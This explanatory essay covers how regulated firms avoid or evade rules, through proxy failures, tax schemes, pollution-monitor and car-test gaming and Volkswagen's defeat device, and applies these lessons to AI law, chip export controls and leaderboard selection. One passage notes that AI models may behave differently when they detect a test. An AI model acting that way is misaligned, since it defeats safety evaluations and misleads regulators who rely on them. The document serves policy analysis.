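# How regulated actors get around rules, and what this implies for regulating AI

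## What counts as getting around a rule

In November 1989, after record levels of ozone, the government of Mexico City banned each car from the roads one weekday a week, based on the last digit of its licence plate. Nearly all drivers obeyed, but many took taxis or bought another car so they could still drive every day, and researchers found no sign of an initial improvement in air quality. When the city extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008, Davis (2017), in *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City*, again found almost no effect.

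Responses of this kind occur wherever the law limits what people or firms may do, including in pollution control, campaign finance, the policing of online content and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). People currently disagree about whether governments should regulate the most capable AI systems, and with what kind of rule. The answer depends partly on how common these responses are and how much of a rule's benefit they destroy.

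### Workaround, avoidance and evasion

A workaround is any response that lowers the burden of a rule without delivering what the rule was for. It counts as avoidance if it keeps to the letter of the law, and as evasion if it breaks the law and relies on escaping detection. A driver with two cars and two plates avoids Mexico City's driving ban, while a driver who takes the banned car out and bribes the police evades it. Davis notes that evasion was harder there because, with so many police about, even a short trip might take several bribes.

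Tax law is the richest source of examples. British employers pay national insurance, a payroll charge, on wages. Financial firms began to pay part of their salaries as large bonuses in shares, which were exempt and which staff could sell at once for cash. Lawmakers then extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. The firms switched to fine wine, which has a clear price and sells quickly but is not traded on a recognised exchange. McBarnet (2001), in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, uses this case to illustrate what she calls "creative compliance". She argues that a person facing a tax bill may pay willingly, pay while grumbling, or hide the income. Anyone who can afford the lawyers may also repackage the income into a form that the law does not cover.

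Other scholars call the grey zone between avoidance and evasion "avoision". The word was in use by 1979, when a collection called *Tax Avoision* appeared (cited in McBarnet 1992, *It’s Not What You Do but the Way that You Do It*). Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use it to classify possible ways around the European Union's AI Act. They count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and benefits the actor more than ordinary compliance would. By that definition, avoision is a kind of avoidance, although they also describe it as on the line between avoidance and evasion.

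The line between avoidance and evasion is often hard to find. McBarnet points out that the legality of a clever scheme is only a claim until a court has ruled on it, and that many such claims succeed because nobody contests them. Even when a scheme loses in court, its users are rarely called fraudsters, which is part of its attraction. Sophistication doesn't distinguish avoidance from evasion either. Private Client Tax's *Tax Avoidance*, a practitioner's guide, quotes a definition under which evasion may include highly sophisticated planning if that planning depends on deceiving the tax authorities. "Avoidance" is therefore best read as conduct with a defensible claim to be legal, some of which will turn out to be illegal.

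Taking advantage of a rule in the way the legislature intended is not a workaround. Tax Policy Associates' *What is tax avoidance?* (2024) sets out a continuum that starts with lawful tax planning, and someone who saves into a pension because the state taxes pensions lightly is doing what the legislature hoped for. Exemptions in AI law can also be used as intended. Yew and colleagues find two aims in the AI Act, to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act's exemption for scientific research serves the first. A laboratory that does research under the exemption uses it as intended, but a company that relabels a commercial product as research is getting around the Act. Calling something a workaround is therefore a claim about the rule's purpose, and reasonable people will disagree about that purpose where legislators had several aims.

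### Why there is a gap to exploit

Legislators care about a harm: damaged lungs, bought politicians, a catastrophe that an AI system helps to cause. They can seldom observe the harm in time to act on it, or trace it to one person's conduct. So they pick a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with the harm, such as a test result, a sum of money or a quantity of computation, and they write the proxy into law. (A rule in the strict sense fixes in advance what it forbids; a standard states a purpose or a duty and leaves its application to a later judgment.)

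A proxy is a compromise from the start. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two practical reasons. Whoever builds the proxy has limited time, so it cannot include long-term outcomes, and limited resources, so it can carry only so much information. Scientific journals, for example, cannot know before publication whether a finding will replicate. Similarly, a regulator who must approve a car before it goes on sale cannot measure its exhaust ten years on. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds a third reason, that people settle for the data they already have, although what is easy to measure is rarely what is important.

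In the 1980s, a British company could control another without meeting the tests that company law used as a proxy for control. A parent company had to include in its published accounts the profits, losses and debts of every company it controlled, so that investors could see the whole group. Control can take many forms, but the Companies Act 1985 relied on two tests: B was a subsidiary of A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital, or if A controlled the composition of B's board. McBarnet describes one of the simplest ways around these tests. B issued equal amounts of ordinary shares and preference shares. A held the ordinary shares and A's bank held the preference shares, so A owned exactly half. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board. But each of A's directors had two votes, and each of the bank's had one. On a board of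 four, A's directors could outvote the bank's by four to two. A therefore controlled B but kept B's debts out of its own accounts.

The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* dates this to 1975 and credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell described the problem before Goodhart, though in a somewhat different form. Goodhart was concerned with how statistical inference breaks down when the rules change, while Campbell was concerned with people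 exploiting a metric once something depends on it, which is closer to the regulator's problem.

In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Questions had been a sign of interest, but students can now also ask them just to earn marks, without learning anything. The number of questions rises and becomes a less reliable sign of interest.

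A proxy can also fail without anyone gaming it, and the two problems can be roughly separated in the case of Mexico City's Saturday driving ban. The ban used plate numbers as a proxy for car trips, trips as a proxy for exhaust, and exhaust as a proxy for air pollution. The last link was weak for some pollutants. According to the emissions inventories that Davis cites, vehicles produced 99% of the city's carbon monoxide but only 23% of its large particulates. Even if the planners' forecast of a 16% cut in vehicles' Saturday particulates had come true, total emissions of these particulates would have fallen by only about 4%. For carbon monoxide, the last link was strong and planners forecast a 17% cut, yet the average reading at the monitoring stations fell by just 2.8%. Drivers' behavior is the likelier explanation for that shortfall. Davis found no rise in the use of buses or trains and no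 drop in visits to the zoo or the anthropology museum, and infers that people got lifts or took taxis, though the city had no continuous traffic count to confirm this.

None of this means that rules always fail, and many people who could get around a rule comply with it anyway. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse. McBarnet argues that gaps in the law do not produce creative compliance by themselves. People also need money or know-how, and they have to see the law as something to shape to their advantage, with no authority of its own.

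### Leaving the market and changing the rule

Two other responses resemble workarounds but should be kept separate. One is leaving the market. A carmaker that drops its diesel models because it cannot meet an emission limit at an acceptable cost has stopped the conduct the limit targeted. The rule may have cost more than intended, and critics of regulation are right to count that cost, but the exhaust from those cars is gone. If the carmaker moves its factory across a border and emits the same smoke there, that is a workaround, at least for pollutants that do the same harm wherever they are released.

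The other is to get the rule changed. American controls on the export of advanced AI chips have met with lobbying, avoidance and suspected evasion. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the US government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Sales under that decision obey the current rule. Chinese developers had meanwhile been renting time on restricted chips in data centres outside China. That was avoidance, or close to it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that a firm that only provides computing capacity falls outside the controls, and describes the question as unsettled. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block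 China from Indirect Access* (2026), the Singapore-based company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of the controls, which would be evasion if true.

Lobbying can weaken a law as much as any workaround. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes how large technology firms have pressed Congress for a federal AI law that would override state laws. Supporters say a single framework would make compliance easier, while critics say it could weaken existing protections. But unlike a workaround, lobbying needs the consent of legislators, and it happens at least partly in the open. Legislators can refuse, as the Senate did when it rejected a broad version of the idea by 99 votes to 1. Lobbying can still make workarounds possible, since McBarnet names lobbying and compromise among the reasons statutes have gaps.

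### The mechanisms

Workarounds differ in which part of a rule they exploit:

- A firm can pass the test, by behaving well under the conditions in which the regulator measures and differently the rest of the time.
- It can stay under a threshold, the number above which a rule or a stricter rule applies, or design its product to fall just outside a legal definition.
- Money or activity can change channel, moving from a route that the rule covers to another that leads to the same end.
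- Users can go round a block that a company has put in place as the law requires, for instance by connecting through a server in another country.
- The activity can move to another jurisdiction, which economists call leakage, or the forbidden goods can cross the border in secret.

Real cases mix these methods. The second car in Mexico City was a change of channel, the fine wine fell just outside a definition, and the rented chips combined a new channel with a foreign address.

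The displacement share measures how much a workaround matters, however it works. It is the fraction of a rule's apparent effect that is false or that reappears elsewhere. If a ban removes 100 car trips from the official count, but 40 of them come back as taxi rides that pollute just as much, the displacement share is 40% and the ban has still prevented 60 trips.

### The laws in question

The US Clean Air Act is meant to limit harmful air pollution, chiefly through national air quality standards and emission limits on vehicles, power stations and factories. US campaign finance law is meant to limit corruption and the appearance of it by capping what donors may give to candidates and parties, barring corporations and foreign nationals from giving to candidates, and making campaigns disclose where their money comes from. Online content rules, which include both statutes and platforms' own terms,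 are meant to limit the spread of illegal or harmful material and keep children away from material meant for adults.

AI law is much younger, and parts of it do not yet apply. The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to be open about safety. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the law identifies those models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model,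 and keeps its strictest duties for large companies. New York's RAISE Act will require similar developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. US export controls already restrict the sale of advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's BIS (2026) issued a further rule against getting around these controls by remote computing in third countries. The rule takes effect once the Federal Register publishes it, which had not happened by 18 November, according to WilmerHale.

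These dates limit what anyone can know about workarounds in AI. In 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act and drew many of their examples from older fields. There can be no record of compliance with the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems before the end of 2027. Chip controls have been in place since 2022 and supply much of the direct evidence so far.

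## Why getting around a rule can pay better than complying

Economists explain workarounds by assuming that a firm will obey a rule, break it or find a lawful way around it, whichever costs least. The theory first covered plain lawbreaking, then tax evasion, and later lawful avoidance.

### Expected punishment

Becker (1974, first published in 1968) argued in *Crime and Punishment* that criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. They commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic offences as well as murder and robbery.

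In the model, the number of offences a person commits depends on p, the probability of conviction; on f, the punishment, converted into a sum of money; and on u, which covers everything else, such as the person's legal earnings. If an offence brings in Y, the person can expect

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction that a given sum brings. For someone indifferent to risk, money can stand in for satisfaction, and the formula shrinks to Y − pf, the takings minus the expected punishment. Only the product of p and f then matters. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters such a person exactly as much as a 50% chance of a $200 fine.

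Catching people is expensive, but a fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives what the offender pays. Becker concluded that a government dealing with risk-neutral offenders would do best to catch very few and punish them heavily. But real offenders seem to respond more to the odds of conviction than to the size of the punishment. People with experience of the courts had long said this, and the two studies of serious crime in the United States that Becker cites usually found it too. A fine also cannot take more from a company than the company owns.

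In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this approach to a taxpayer deciding how much income to declare. The taxpayer earns W, declares X and pays tax on X at rate t. With probability p, the tax office discovers the true income and charges a penalty at rate s on the undeclared part. The taxpayer keeps W − tX if the tax office doesn't find out, and W − tX − s(W − X) if it does. Hiding one more dollar saves t and adds an expected penalty of ps, so it pays to hide at least a little whenever ps is less than t. This holds even for cautious people, because a very small gamble carries very little risk, so caution only affects how much they hide.

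With a hypothetical tax rate of 30% and a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to reach six times the hidden income, or twenty times the unpaid tax, before complete honesty paid. Few tax offices charge penalties close to that, so the theory predicts that nearly everyone who can hide income will hide some. Yet many people hide none, and *An Evasive Topic*, a review of this theory, considers other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences that might explain why.

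### Adding lawful avoidance

Neither model has a place for the British firms that paid bonuses in fine wine, who had no need to conceal what they were doing. A firm with good lawyers has three options, and their costs are as follows:

- Complying costs C.
- Evading costs E + pF, where E is the cost of breaking the rule and hiding it, p is the probability of detection and F is the fine.
- Avoiding costs A + qF, where A is the cost of the lawful scheme, including advisers and any inconvenience, and q is the probability that the authorities treat the scheme as a breach after all.

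For a hypothetical firm, complying with a rule costs 10 million. Evasion costs 1 million to arrange and carries a 10% chance of a 40 million fine, so its expected cost is 5 million. Avoidance costs 3 million and carries no legal risk. A legislature that dislikes this result can raise the fine to 100 million. It can also replace the precise rule with a standard based on the rule's purpose, under which avoidance counts as a breach 30% of the time.

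| | Comply | Evade | Avoid | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise rule, fine of 40 | 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | Avoid |
| Precise rule, fine of 100 | 10 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 3 | Avoid |
| Purposive standard, fine of 40 | 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 12 = 15 | Evade |
| Purposive standard, fine of 100 | 10 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 3 + 30 = 33 | Comply |

The higher fine has no effect on its own, because a firm that stays within the letter of the law never pays it. The standard on its own makes matters worse in one respect, because the firm gives up a scheme it could have defended in court and starts hiding what it does. Compliance becomes the cheapest option only when the two are combined.

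In general, compliance is cheapest when pF is greater than C − E and qF is greater than C − A. For this firm, the expected fine has to exceed 9 for evasion and 7 for avoidance. If q is zero, no fine is large enough to meet the second condition. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 25% meets the first condition as well as raising the fine to 100 does, so the standard would then succeed with the fine still at 40. A regulator could also make compliance cheaper. If compliance cost less than 3, the firm would comply under the original rule.

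This simplified example assumes that the firm knows the odds, doesn't mind risk, and treats a fine as just another cost. It also uses a single number, q, to cover two separate events, since an official has to notice the scheme and a court has to rule against it.

### What keeps the cost of avoidance up

If avoidance is this cheap, it is odd that firms don't do more of it. Pollman (2019) points out in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* that gaps and differences between laws are abundant, yet few scholars have asked what stops firms from using them. Fleischer (2010), in the *Texas Law Review*, gives the most developed answer. He studied "regulatory arbitrage", which he defines as restructuring a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment. Most of this is avoidance in the sense used here.

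Arbitrage needs a close substitute for the regulated transaction, and whether a substitute is close enough can depend on what the person wants from it. When Fleischer wrote, foreigners who owned American shares faced a 30% tax on their dividends. Some of them instead bought a contract from an investment bank, called a total-return swap, which paid them whatever the shares would have paid. The payments were not dividends, so the tax did not apply. The investor had to pay the bank's fee, understand the contract, and accept the risk that the bank would default. The investor also got no vote at shareholders' meetings. Someone who only wanted the income would hardly miss the vote, but the swap would be useless to an activist who wanted to change how the company was run.

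Fleischer lists five constraints on arbitrage: legal, transaction-cost, professional, ethical and political. Transaction costs, which include all the ordinary costs of doing business in a roundabout way, best explain who avoids rules and who does not.

Some of the costs of getting around a rule are information costs. Everyone involved has to understand the new structure and check that the other parties will keep their side of the deal. Hedge funds, for example, wanted to buy shares of bank loans as soon as the banks had made them, but an immediate purchase risked a tax bill. So they waited about two days, with no contract, just an informal understanding that both sides would then trade at the agreed price. That works between parties who deal with each other all the time, but a bank would not have trusted an unknown fund in the same way.

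Agency costs arise because managers run the company with the shareholders' money. A complicated structure that hides profits from the tax office can also hide what the managers are taking for themselves, and investors know this. Fleischer cites studies which found that share prices tend to fall on news that a company has used a tax shelter, and fall less if the company is well governed. Another of these studies found that private firms backed by private equity, whose owners watch managers closely, paid 14.2% less income tax per dollar of adjusted pre-tax profit than other private firms. But agency costs don't always deter companies. Many carry on with aggressive schemes that reduce their own value, possibly because the managers who choose the schemes gain from them.

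Opacity costs build up as schemes accumulate and nobody can see how they all fit together any more. They seem to burden small businesses heavily. Start-ups backed by venture capital usually organise themselves as corporations, although partnerships would appear to save them tax, partly because a partnership's accounts soon become overwhelming. The energy company Enron was much less affected. It had more than 3,000 off-balance-sheet arrangements by the time it collapsed, and its shareholders had put up with the opacity for years.

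Fleischer thinks professional and ethical constraints have become "almost trivial". Clients who once relied on one law firm now use many, and can go from firm to firm until they get the opinion they want. He bases this partly on interviews with about a dozen lawyers, chosen because he knew them and they worked at top New York firms, so it describes the most aggressive end of the profession better than the rest. Political constraints matter most to firms without good connections, since well-connected ones can often negotiate how officials will treat a deal.

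Legal constraints can work by deliberately raising transaction costs. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American doctors and dentists invested in ventures such as alpaca farms, which produced paper losses they could deduct from their salaries. Congress then stopped investors from deducting such losses from other income unless they took an active part in the business. The tax saving was still available, but a busy doctor now had to spend time on the farm to get it.

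All these costs are less of a burden for large, well-governed and well-advised firms. Fleischer concludes that arbitrage makes much of antitrust, banking, securities and tax law "effectively optional for sophisticated clients", while small and new businesses bear the full burden. AI may make legal search cheaper, which would help more of these businesses find ways around the law too. Fleischer thinks avoiding a bad rule may do good, since some rules exist only because an interest group wanted them.

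### How competition spreads a workaround

In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, and their trades close the price gap. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage doesn't close the gap. Two transactions with the same economic content keep different prices for as long as the law burdens one more than the other. A loophole therefore stays available to other firms after one firm has used it.

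Rivals then have a reason to do the same. In the invented example, the firm that avoids the rule has costs 7 million lower than a competitor that complies, and can cut its prices accordingly. If the industry's profits are thin, the competitor has to copy the scheme, lose money or leave the market. In a real case, Amazon avoided sales tax for its first fifteen years, which according to Pollman let it undercut local retailers by 8 to 10%. This is evidence of pressure on rivals more than of imitation, because retailers with local shops could not easily avoid the tax themselves.

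Competition changed behavior throughout British Columbia's halibut fishery. To reduce overfishing, the provincial government cut the number of licences and shortened the season from 60 days to 6. *Licit and Illicit Responses to Regulation* (2025) recounts that the fishermen bought larger boats and caught 50% more halibut in six days than they had in sixty. The rule limited time at sea as a proxy for fish caught, and anyone who kept a small boat would have lost out to competitors with larger ones.

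Advisers also carry workarounds from firm to firm. One tax lawyer told Fleischer that when no rules yet covered a new financial instrument, the firms that handled it most would work out together how to treat it. Another described clients who answer unwelcome advice by naming a respected lawyer who supposedly thinks the scheme is fine. Once enough reputable firms use a structure, an adviser who refuses to approve it starts to look eccentric.

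### Why so many people comply anyway

The simple model predicts more cheating than actually occurs, partly because cheating is often harder than it looks. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers or banks had already reported to the authority, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that others had reported.

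This is good evidence for Becker's model if p is the actual chance of getting caught, not the average audit rate. A Danish employee who hides wages is almost certain to get caught. But a high chance of detection removes evasion, not avoidance, as the invented example implies and Mexico City's law-abiding taxi passengers showed.

The risk of detection only partly explains why people comply. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about everyday offenses such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. People's sense of right and wrong and their belief that the authorities were legitimate predicted compliance better than their fear of punishment did. Their belief in the authorities' legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly. The survey relied on self-reported behavior and covered individuals,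 not companies with legal departments, so it is weaker evidence about the firms that AI laws regulate.

Firms do have reputations to protect. Pollman describes how the ride-hailing company Uber lost its London licence in 2017 after a run of scandals. The city's transport authority cited Uber's failings on public safety and its Greyball software, which Uber had used elsewhere to show officials a fake version of the app so they could not catch drivers operating illegally. Uber got a shorter licence than usual in 2018, after agreeing to new local leadership, a system for reporting crimes and independent oversight. But customers liked the cheaper fares that came from classing drivers as contractors, a practice closer to avoidance. Pollman notes that public disapproval only constrains a company when people can see what it is doing and object to it.

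The model can include norms and reputation as an extra cost, M, on top of the fine. Suppose the managers of the invented firm would give up 6 million to avoid knowingly breaking the law. Under the purposive standard with a fine of 40, evasion now costs them 11 instead of 5, so they comply. The prediction that a standard drives firms into evasion therefore depends on managers not having this reluctance. Under the original precise rule, their reluctance changes nothing, because avoidance is lawful, or at least defensible. Most people attach a much smaller M to it, and it still costs 3. Norms therefore probably do more to prevent evasion than to prevent avoidance.

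In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators respond to these mixed motives by starting with persuasion and moving up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence, going as far as each firm's conduct requires. A regulator that punishes every breach alienates firms that were trying to comply, and one that only persuades is easily exploited by firms that were not. The approach needs a regulator that deals with the same firms repeatedly and a final sanction that the firms believe it will use. London had both in its dealings with Uber. The approach is much harder to use when a regulator deals with a company only once, or cannot close it down without doing too much harm.

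### Conditions that favour workarounds

If this account is right, workarounds should be common under the conditions below and rare where most of those conditions are absent. A rule that still achieves its purpose when nearly all of the conditions are present would be evidence against the account.

- Complying costs much more than the workaround. Stricter rules tend to widen the difference, as when tighter emission limits raise a carmaker's private gain from gaming the test.
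- A close substitute is available, so that the firm can keep nearly all of the income, control or product performance it wanted.
- The expected penalty is small beside the saving. Poor detection should favour evasion, while good detection combined with a precise rule and literal-minded courts should favour avoidance.
- The people or firms under the rule are rich, well advised or able to use one scheme many times. Small firms and individuals should comply more often, unless someone sells them a ready-made workaround.
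- Rivals can copy the workaround, and customers either benefit from it or cannot tell the difference.
- The public does not see the conduct or does not mind it, and those under the rule have little respect for it.

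## Passing the test without changing the conduct

Most regulators can measure only occasionally or under set conditions. A firm that knows when or how they will measure can comply during the test and save money the rest of the time. The regulator's own figures come from the test, so detecting this requires a second, independent measurement under ordinary conditions. Researchers have taken such measurements several times for air pollution and car exhaust, and found gaps between the two results that range from very small to very large.

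### Air monitors on a public calendar

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air and uses more than 1,200 monitoring sites to check whether counties meet them. At most sites, staff have to collect and analyse filters by hand. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $41,000 a year if it measured every day and about $21,000 if it measured every sixth day, so the agency lets many sites measure every sixth day. It publishes a calendar of the next year's measurement dates. Random dates would give no warning, but they are harder to administer.

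In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that measure pollution one day in six. The satellite estimates particle pollution from how much sunlight the particles block, whether or not the monitors on the ground are running. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so a difference on the scheduled days is probably a response to the monitoring schedule. The air around these sites held 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. The gap disappeared when a site closed, and there was none around sites that measured every day.

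The gap varied widely around this average. It was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. Failing is expensive because new factories in a failing county must install the cleanest available technology whatever it costs, and the federal government can block highway projects there. People seem to have cut back when their county was most at risk of failing, as the cost comparison in the previous section would predict.

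It is less clear who cut back. The EPA passes or fails whole counties, so a single factory gains little from polluting less on a monitored day unless others do the same. Zou looked at public warnings, which local governments use to ask residents to pollute less when the air is bad. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the response. The counties with the largest gaps also tended to have many wood product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they have some choice about when to operate. Timing a warning for a monitored day breaks no law, so at least this part of the response was avoidance.

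The air was cleaner on monitored days. Zou's evidence from closed sites suggests that firms reduced pollution on those days rather than moving it to the next day. Pollution on the other five days was the same as it would have been otherwise. If pollution falls by 1.6% on one day in six and stays the same on the rest, the true average falls by about 0.27% while the monitors record the full 1.6%, so five-sixths of the recorded improvement is false. This displacement share of five-sixths applies only to the last-minute effort, not to everything the Clean Air Act has done for air quality.

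### Monitors that stop, and wind that helps

State and local agencies run the air-quality monitors, and a monitor is usually allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming they were like the others. Many of these agencies also forecast air quality, so they know when bad air is coming.

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge from Fort Lee, New Jersey, as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed faulty equipment, and the gap did begin three days before the lanes closed. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found that over 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, the monitor's rate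 of producing readings fell by about a third on the day of the alert. They do not try to settle what happened during the lane closures.

They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, some monitors would look suspicious by chance, so the researchers compared each monitor's result with its results when the alert dates were chosen at random. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that were failing the federal limits were 64% more likely to look suspicious than monitors in other counties of the same state.

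EPA officials told the researchers that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance so that they are ready for a pollution episode. That may well be true in some cases, but the missing days distort the figures whatever the motive. Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors and atmospheric models to estimate the missing readings, and found that the suspicious monitors, unlike the others, had missed a disproportionate number of very polluted days.

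A monitor that runs continuously can still miss pollution if the wind carries it away. *Go with the Wind* (Sun, 2025) studied American coal-fired power plants from 2011 to 2022. When the wind was one standard deviation more favourable, carrying more of a plant's smoke away from the nearest monitor, the plant emitted 0.8% more sulphur dioxide and 0.4% more nitrogen oxides. It burned no more fuel, so Sun infers that operators were turning down their pollution controls, which cost money to run. The effect was stronger in counties that exceeded the pollution limits, and was not significant where the nearest monitor was in another state. Gas-fired plants, which are cleaner, showed no such response.

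These plants also have instruments in their chimneys that send hourly readings to the government, and Sun's emissions data come from them. So the plants reported the extra pollution to the government, but it didn't reach the monitors used to decide whether a county passes.

The effect is also tiny compared with the reductions that regulation has helped to achieve. Average emissions of both pollutants from American power plants fell by more than 90% between 1995 and 2022 under several federal programmes, though cheap natural gas also helped. A regulator could reasonably decide that preventing gaming on this scale isn't worth the cost.

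### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers gamed their test on a much larger scale. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and it began enforcing the limit in 2012. No manufacturer met the limit when it was announced. If manufacturers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

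The law used a laboratory test as its proxy. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill, and technicians calculated its fuel use from the exhaust. The laboratories were separate companies, but the carmakers paid them. The test rules left many things unspecified and did not expressly forbid carmakers to modify the test car. Carmakers removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run especially well at the speeds in the test.

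Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel ratings with their fuel use on the road. They used a Dutch fuel-card company's records of fuel purchased and car mileage, covering 66 million visits to filling stations by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel than their ratings implied, and the gap was fairly stable. It then grew to an average of over 50% for 2014 models. The pattern was similar for all manufacturers.

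By this measure, about 65% of the improvement in the ratings since the policy began was false. In a hypothetical example, a car's rating falls from 7 litres per 100 kilometres to 5, while its real consumption falls from 7.7 to 7. The rating has improved by 2 litres but real consumption by only 0.7, so the remaining 1.3 litres, or 65% of the rated improvement, is false.

Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their fuel, so they had little reason to drive economically. That may have made the gap larger, but it would not explain why the gap started to grow just when the ratings began to matter for tax and regulation. The remaining 35% was a real improvement, and Reynaert had earlier found that carmakers met the standard through both better technology and gaming.

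Car buyers may have benefited from the deception, even those who believed the ratings. Honest compliance would have forced manufacturers to sell more of their efficient models and fewer of the cars people preferred. Gaming let them meet the limit more cheaply, and they passed some of the saving on in lower prices. But buyers who trusted the ratings underestimated their fuel bills, and some chose a car they would otherwise have rejected. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market, the benefit from lower prices was roughly ten times the loss from mistaken choices, under a wide range of assumptions. Without a carbon policy, buyers would have lost from higher prices as well as mistaken choices, because sellers can charge more for a car with a falsely good rating.

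The environment benefited only from the real part of the improvement. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emissions cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014, assuming that a ton of carbon does $40 of damage. People who think cars are cheap to run may also buy more of them. Reynaert and Sallee accept that gaming could benefit society as a whole if the standard was too strict, as some critics of such standards believe.

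They also find that the policy roughly tripled what a single manufacturer could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest. Customers were better off and competitors were under pressure to do the same, so nobody in the market had much reason to complain.

### Volkswagen

Many of these laboratory tricks were lawful, or at least not clearly forbidden, but what Volkswagen did was illegal. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and found that two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. In September 2015, the EPA announced that the company had installed a "defeat device", which American law bans. The device was software that detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen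 admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

Running the same test more often would not have caught this. Stricter test rules could have prevented much of the lawful gaming, and American fuel-economy law was already far more explicit about the test car and the procedure. But stricter rules would not have stopped software that responded to the test itself.

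### What AI developers choose to submit

AI law also relies on tests. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. The results can mislead because a developer picks which version to test or which scores to publish, or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

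The best-known case of selection involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place ranking for its model Llama 4 Maverick. It had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and when the leaderboard's operators ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned that the submitted version was "experimental", but the operators said Meta should have been clearer. This is close to what carmakers did when they sent a specially prepared car to the laboratory.

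*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the same leaderboard before the release. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score makes a company look better even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 equally good variants will score about two standard deviations too high on average. The leaderboard's operators replied that they had openly allowed testing before release, and disputed how much it helped.

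No law depended on this ranking, so this was not strictly a workaround. But a developer that has to report safety tests to a regulator could do the same if it is allowed to run unlimited tests and report only some of them.

### Models that recognise a test

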